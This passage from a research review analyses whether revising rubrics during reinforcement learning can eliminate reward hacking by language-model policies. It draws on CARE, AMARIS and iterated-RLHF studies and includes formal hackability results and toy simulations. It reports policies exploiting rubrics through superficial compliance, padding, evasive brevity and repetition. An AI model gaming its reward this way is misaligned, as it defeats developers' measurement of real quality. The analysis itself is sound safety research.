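Someone who expects revision to converge must assume that there are only a few kinds of exploit, that the rubric writer detects each one, that each repair holds, and that no repair opens another exploit. If all four assumptions are true, each repair shortens a finite list of exploits until none remain.

Some evidence supports the claim that there are only a few kinds of exploit. Li and colleagues sorted CARE's repairs into six classes with 24 types, and Wu and colleagues sorted the main faults behind AMARIS's defensive updates into six. However, some of these types are very broad. CARE's "superficial compliance", for example, covers any answer that has the outward signs of meeting a criterion without meeting its intent. That could be a different exploit for every criterion. A single repair wouldn't close the whole type, because CARE's writer has to word each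 repair narrowly enough to avoid penalizing honest answers.

CARE's audit didn't count the exploits its writer missed, so it's harder to tell how well the writer detects exploits. If the writer misses an exploit on every pass, that exploit stays open however long training lasts.

Repairs don't always last. In the AMARIS case where the policy repeated a correct chemical equation under several headings, the updater had already edited separate criteria for the answer block, its heading and its style, but the repetition kept coming back, according to the stored summaries. The updater then merged the criteria. The answer printed after that change has only one final answer section, but one answer isn't enough to show whether the repair lasted.

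AMARIS's records also include repairs that opened new exploits, contrary to the premise that none do. A general penalty for refusals led to overly direct answers about risky doses, and a rule against long answers made some explanations too brief.

The list can still run out if the last two premises hold only partly. Suppose there are $N$ detectable exploits, each attempted repair fails with probability $q$, and each attempt opens $m$ new exploits on average. An attempt then shortens the list by $1-q-m$ on average, so clearing it takes about

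$$\frac{N}{1-q-m}$$

attempts. With 24 exploits and one repair in five failing, this is 30 attempts if repairs open nothing new, 48 if $m$ is 0.3, and 240 if $m$ is 0.7. Once $m$ reaches 0.8, the list no longer shrinks on average. No study covered here has measured $q$ or $m$.

Training also has to last long enough for revision to converge. In CARE's main run, only about two revisions of each prompt's rubric could influence the policy. If a prompt had more than two exploits, some would still be open when training ended, unless repairs on other prompts discouraged them too.

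### The case against convergence

Longer training gives rare exploits more chances to appear and earn reward, because the policy keeps trying new answers. CARE's main run sampled 16 rollouts for each of 96 prompts over 300 steps, or about 460,000 answers. If a policy used some exploit once in a million answers, the exploit would have a 37% chance of appearing at least once in that run and a 99% chance in a run ten times as long. The real frequency changes as the policy learns.

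Repairs also change which exploits earn the most reward. If the rubric writer closes every exploit that the judge can recognize, the ones it can't recognize still earn as much as before, and the model no longer has easier exploits to learn instead. Training therefore favours the exploits that are hardest to detect.

There is a formal reason to doubt that revision can remove every possible exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they disagree about which of two policies is better. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under each. The rewards are hackable if the set of allowed policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

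$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, some policy change would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

Their theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in an environment with finitely many states and actions where every state can be reached. It shows that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

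This is a very strict standard, as an invented rubric for one prompt shows:

| Answer | True quality | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

The rubric ranks all three answers correctly but is still hackable. A policy that writes the good answer 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time has an average quality of 0.6 and an average reward of 0.6. A policy that always writes the fair answer has a lower quality, 0.5, but a higher reward, 0.8. To be unhackable, the rubric would also have to match the relative sizes of the differences in quality, which a list of yes-or-no criteria is unlikely to do.

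However, a rubric counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, whether or not training would make that change. In this example, the policy that earns the most reward always writes the good answer. Under the idealized update used earlier, average quality would never fall on the way to that policy, because each step multiplies the probability of a better answer by a larger factor. This holds even if the rubric changes at every step, as long as each version ranks the answers correctly. Revision can therefore work without producing an unhackable rubric. But the ranking has to stay correct for all the answers the policy might write, and the idealized update omits the noise and the interactions between prompts of real training.

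Skalse and colleagues also show that if the set of allowed policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Their example is a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three rooms. If all three are equally valuable, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Adding a reward for cleaning the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable.

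Adding a criterion can also open a new exploit, even when the criterion rewards something valuable. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. A proxy that rewards only the kitchen is unhackable, because a clean kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. If the proxy also rewards the attic, it scores cleaning the attic and kitchen, which is worth 4, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth 4.5.

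*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker standard, requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. That guarantee would prevent the worst outcomes, but quality could still rise and then fall most of the way back to where it started.

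### How length and completeness can alternate

A policy that pads its answers may earn a penalty for length. It then learns to write short, evasive answers, so the rubric writer demands completeness, and the padding returns. Suppose the policy can write three kinds of answer, and the judge gives up to five marks for completeness and five for brevity:

| Answer | Completeness | Brevity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
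| Padded | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Short and evasive | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The balanced answer never comes first when the rubric contains only one of the criteria, but it wins when the rubric contains both.

This example uses the idealized update with a step size of 0.1, marks converted to a reward between 0 and 1, and all three answers equally common at the start. After 100 steps with only the completeness criterion, 98% of answers are padded. If the rubric writer then replaces completeness with brevity, the balanced answer becomes the most common after about 67 more steps, but the evasive one overtakes it 150 steps after the switch. If the writer waits until evasive answers are common before bringing completeness back, the policy starts to shift in the opposite direction.

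When the rubric includes both criteria throughout training, the balanced answer reaches 58% after 100 steps and 91% after 300. Progress is slower because the balanced answer leads by only one mark out of ten, but the policy doesn't swing between extremes.

Switching between the two criteria at every step would have the same result as keeping both, because the policy responds to the sum of its past rewards. Alternating does harm only when each phase lasts long enough for the policy to reach an extreme. This could realistically happen with per-prompt rubrics, which may go 94 steps between visits in CARE and 276 in RLER.

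Keeping every criterion also has drawbacks. A longer rubric takes more marking and leaves more room for error, and its criteria can conflict. Suppose one all-or-nothing criterion requires an answer to cover five points and another limits it to 100 words. A good answer that covers four points in 150 words fails both and scores 0, while a padded answer that covers all five points and an evasive answer that stays under the limit each score 1. If failing either criterion set the total to 0, all three answers would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them.

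CARE's instructions tell the writer not to add a criterion that conflicts with an existing one. In the DNA gyrase case, AMARIS's updater avoided such a conflict by rewarding relevant explanation instead of penalizing length again.

AMARIS's records show only half of the cycle, in which answers went from long to overly short. None of the experiments described here tracked a policy from padding to evasion and back.

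### What CARE's longer runs show

The best evidence on whether revision keeps working comes from Li and colleagues' 300-step comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with several kinds of rubric and tracked how often each policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's anchors:

| Rubric used in training | Win rate during training |
|---|---|
| Static | Peaks near step 100, then falls |
| Static, with two general criteria against hacking | Starts to fall after about step 220 |
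| Sharpening only | Peaks near step 200, then falls |
| Repair only | Fairly stable, but levels off early |
| Repair and sharpening | Still rising at step 300 |

Sharpening alone doesn't prevent a decline, even though it rewrites the rubric throughout training, so frequent revision isn't enough. Li and colleagues point out that the curve can't show whether the decline came from loopholes in the original criteria or in the new ones.

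Repair alone seems to have prevented the decline but did not keep quality rising. At step 300, the win rate with repair alone was 23 points below the complete method's (95% confidence interval: 15 to 29 points). Closing loopholes may stop a policy from getting worse without doing much to reward further improvement. Sharpening rewards that improvement, and repair may then keep the policy from exploiting the new criteria.

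The complete method's improvement is unlikely to be a fluke, because it also appeared in three repeat runs with different random seeds and in the independent comparison with Qwen3-8B-Thinking. In that comparison, the win rate rose by 14, 22 and 17 points over successive 100-step periods, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show what would happen in a longer run, though. At step 200, the policy trained with two general precautions had not begun to decline either. The complete method may have prevented overoptimization or only postponed it beyond step 300. The results also come from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a more capable one might find exploits that CARE's writer misses.

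Li and colleagues don't report how often an exploit recurred after a repair. Much of the data needed to measure this should already exist, because the judge checks every later rollout against each prohibition. The share of rollouts that violate a prohibition when training returns to the same prompt would show whether the repair held. Researchers could then apply the prohibition to other prompts, where it makes sense, to see whether the exploit had moved there. A different judge should do this checking, since the training judge might have stopped recognizing the exploit.

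### Could a finished rubric replace the process?

If revision eventually produces a good enough rubric, developers could freeze it and use it for later training runs. Wu and colleagues tested this by taking the final rubric from a complete AMARIS run and training a new policy on it from the start. All the runs in the comparison used the same starting model, data and amount of training. These are the results with global rubrics:

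| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFEval | InfoBench | IFBench | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 80.6 | 85.1 | 35.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 35.3 | 57.4 | 40.9 |
| Final rubric, fixed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 81.3 | 86.3 | 36.1 | 59.9 | 41.7 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 36.3 | 60.3 | 41.8 |

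Summed over the seven benchmarks, the fixed final rubric achieved 86% of online revision's improvement over the initial rubric, and 90% with per-prompt rubrics. Most of AMARIS's benefit therefore came from better criteria, and a new policy could get that benefit without further revision.

Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to online revision adapting the rubric to each stage of training. Online revision scored higher in 11 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other three, which suggests a small but real advantage. But no gap exceeded 0.4 points, and most were smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model.

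This result seems to be evidence against an endless series of new exploits. If the policy had kept finding damaging exploits, a rubric frozen for 400 steps should have done much worse than one the updater could keep repairing. The final rubric may have covered most of the exploits that a 7-billion-parameter policy finds in that time.

The benchmarks may also have missed the exploits. Wu and colleagues report only final scores for this comparison, which would not show whether a policy had peaked and then declined. They also did not count exploits under the fixed final rubric. A count would have been especially useful because AMARIS had removed many of its guards by the end, so a new policy would start training with fewer guards than AMARIS used midway through its own run.

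Producing the final rubric takes one complete run with online revision, so reusing it makes most sense for a developer who plans several similar runs. Wu and colleagues warn that it may transfer poorly to other model families, whose faults can differ. A longer run could also reveal exploits that never appeared in the original 400 steps.

### Evidence from repeatedly retrained reward models

Among tested methods that repair the reward for more than one full cycle, the closest to rubric revision is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy trains on the reward model's scores. Developers can then collect choices between the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated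 RLHF*, asked whether repeating this process solves overoptimization, postpones it or creates a recurring cycle.

The experiment ran for four rounds, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model judged answers in place of people. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from those choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds.

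Overoptimization became less severe over the rounds but did not disappear. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances when the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, mostly in the first three rounds. Even in the fourth, the two diverged again when the policy moved far from its starting point.

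Training each reward model on the choices from all rounds worked better than using only the latest choices or a fixed-size sample. This is some evidence for keeping old criteria in a rubric instead of starting over. However, combining the rounds also gave the reward model more data, which alone could explain the benefit.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and returning to the original model every time was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, which they attribute to the policy's answers becoming too uniform. Blending the latest policy with its starting point helped on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

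OnlineRubrics, RLER, CARE and AMARIS all keep training the same policy after a revision. If the revision comes late, the policy's answers may already be too uniform to include the better ones it needs to learn from. But Wolf and colleagues left each reward model unchanged for 6,000 steps, far longer than CARE or AMARIS trained in total. Online revision could catch an exploit before the policy's answers become that uniform.

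Wolf and colleagues' setting was easier in one respect, because the gold model that defined true quality also supplied the corrections. A rubric writer has to infer what went wrong without access to true quality. The RLHF models were also very small, so larger ones may go through a different number of rounds before progress slows.

If a repair comes late, a developer could return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread and continue training with the revised rubric. AMARIS tested an extreme version of this by restarting from the original model with the final rubric held fixed, and benchmark scores were only slightly lower. Returning to an intermediate checkpoint would preserve more of the earlier training, but none of the rubric experiments described here included this.
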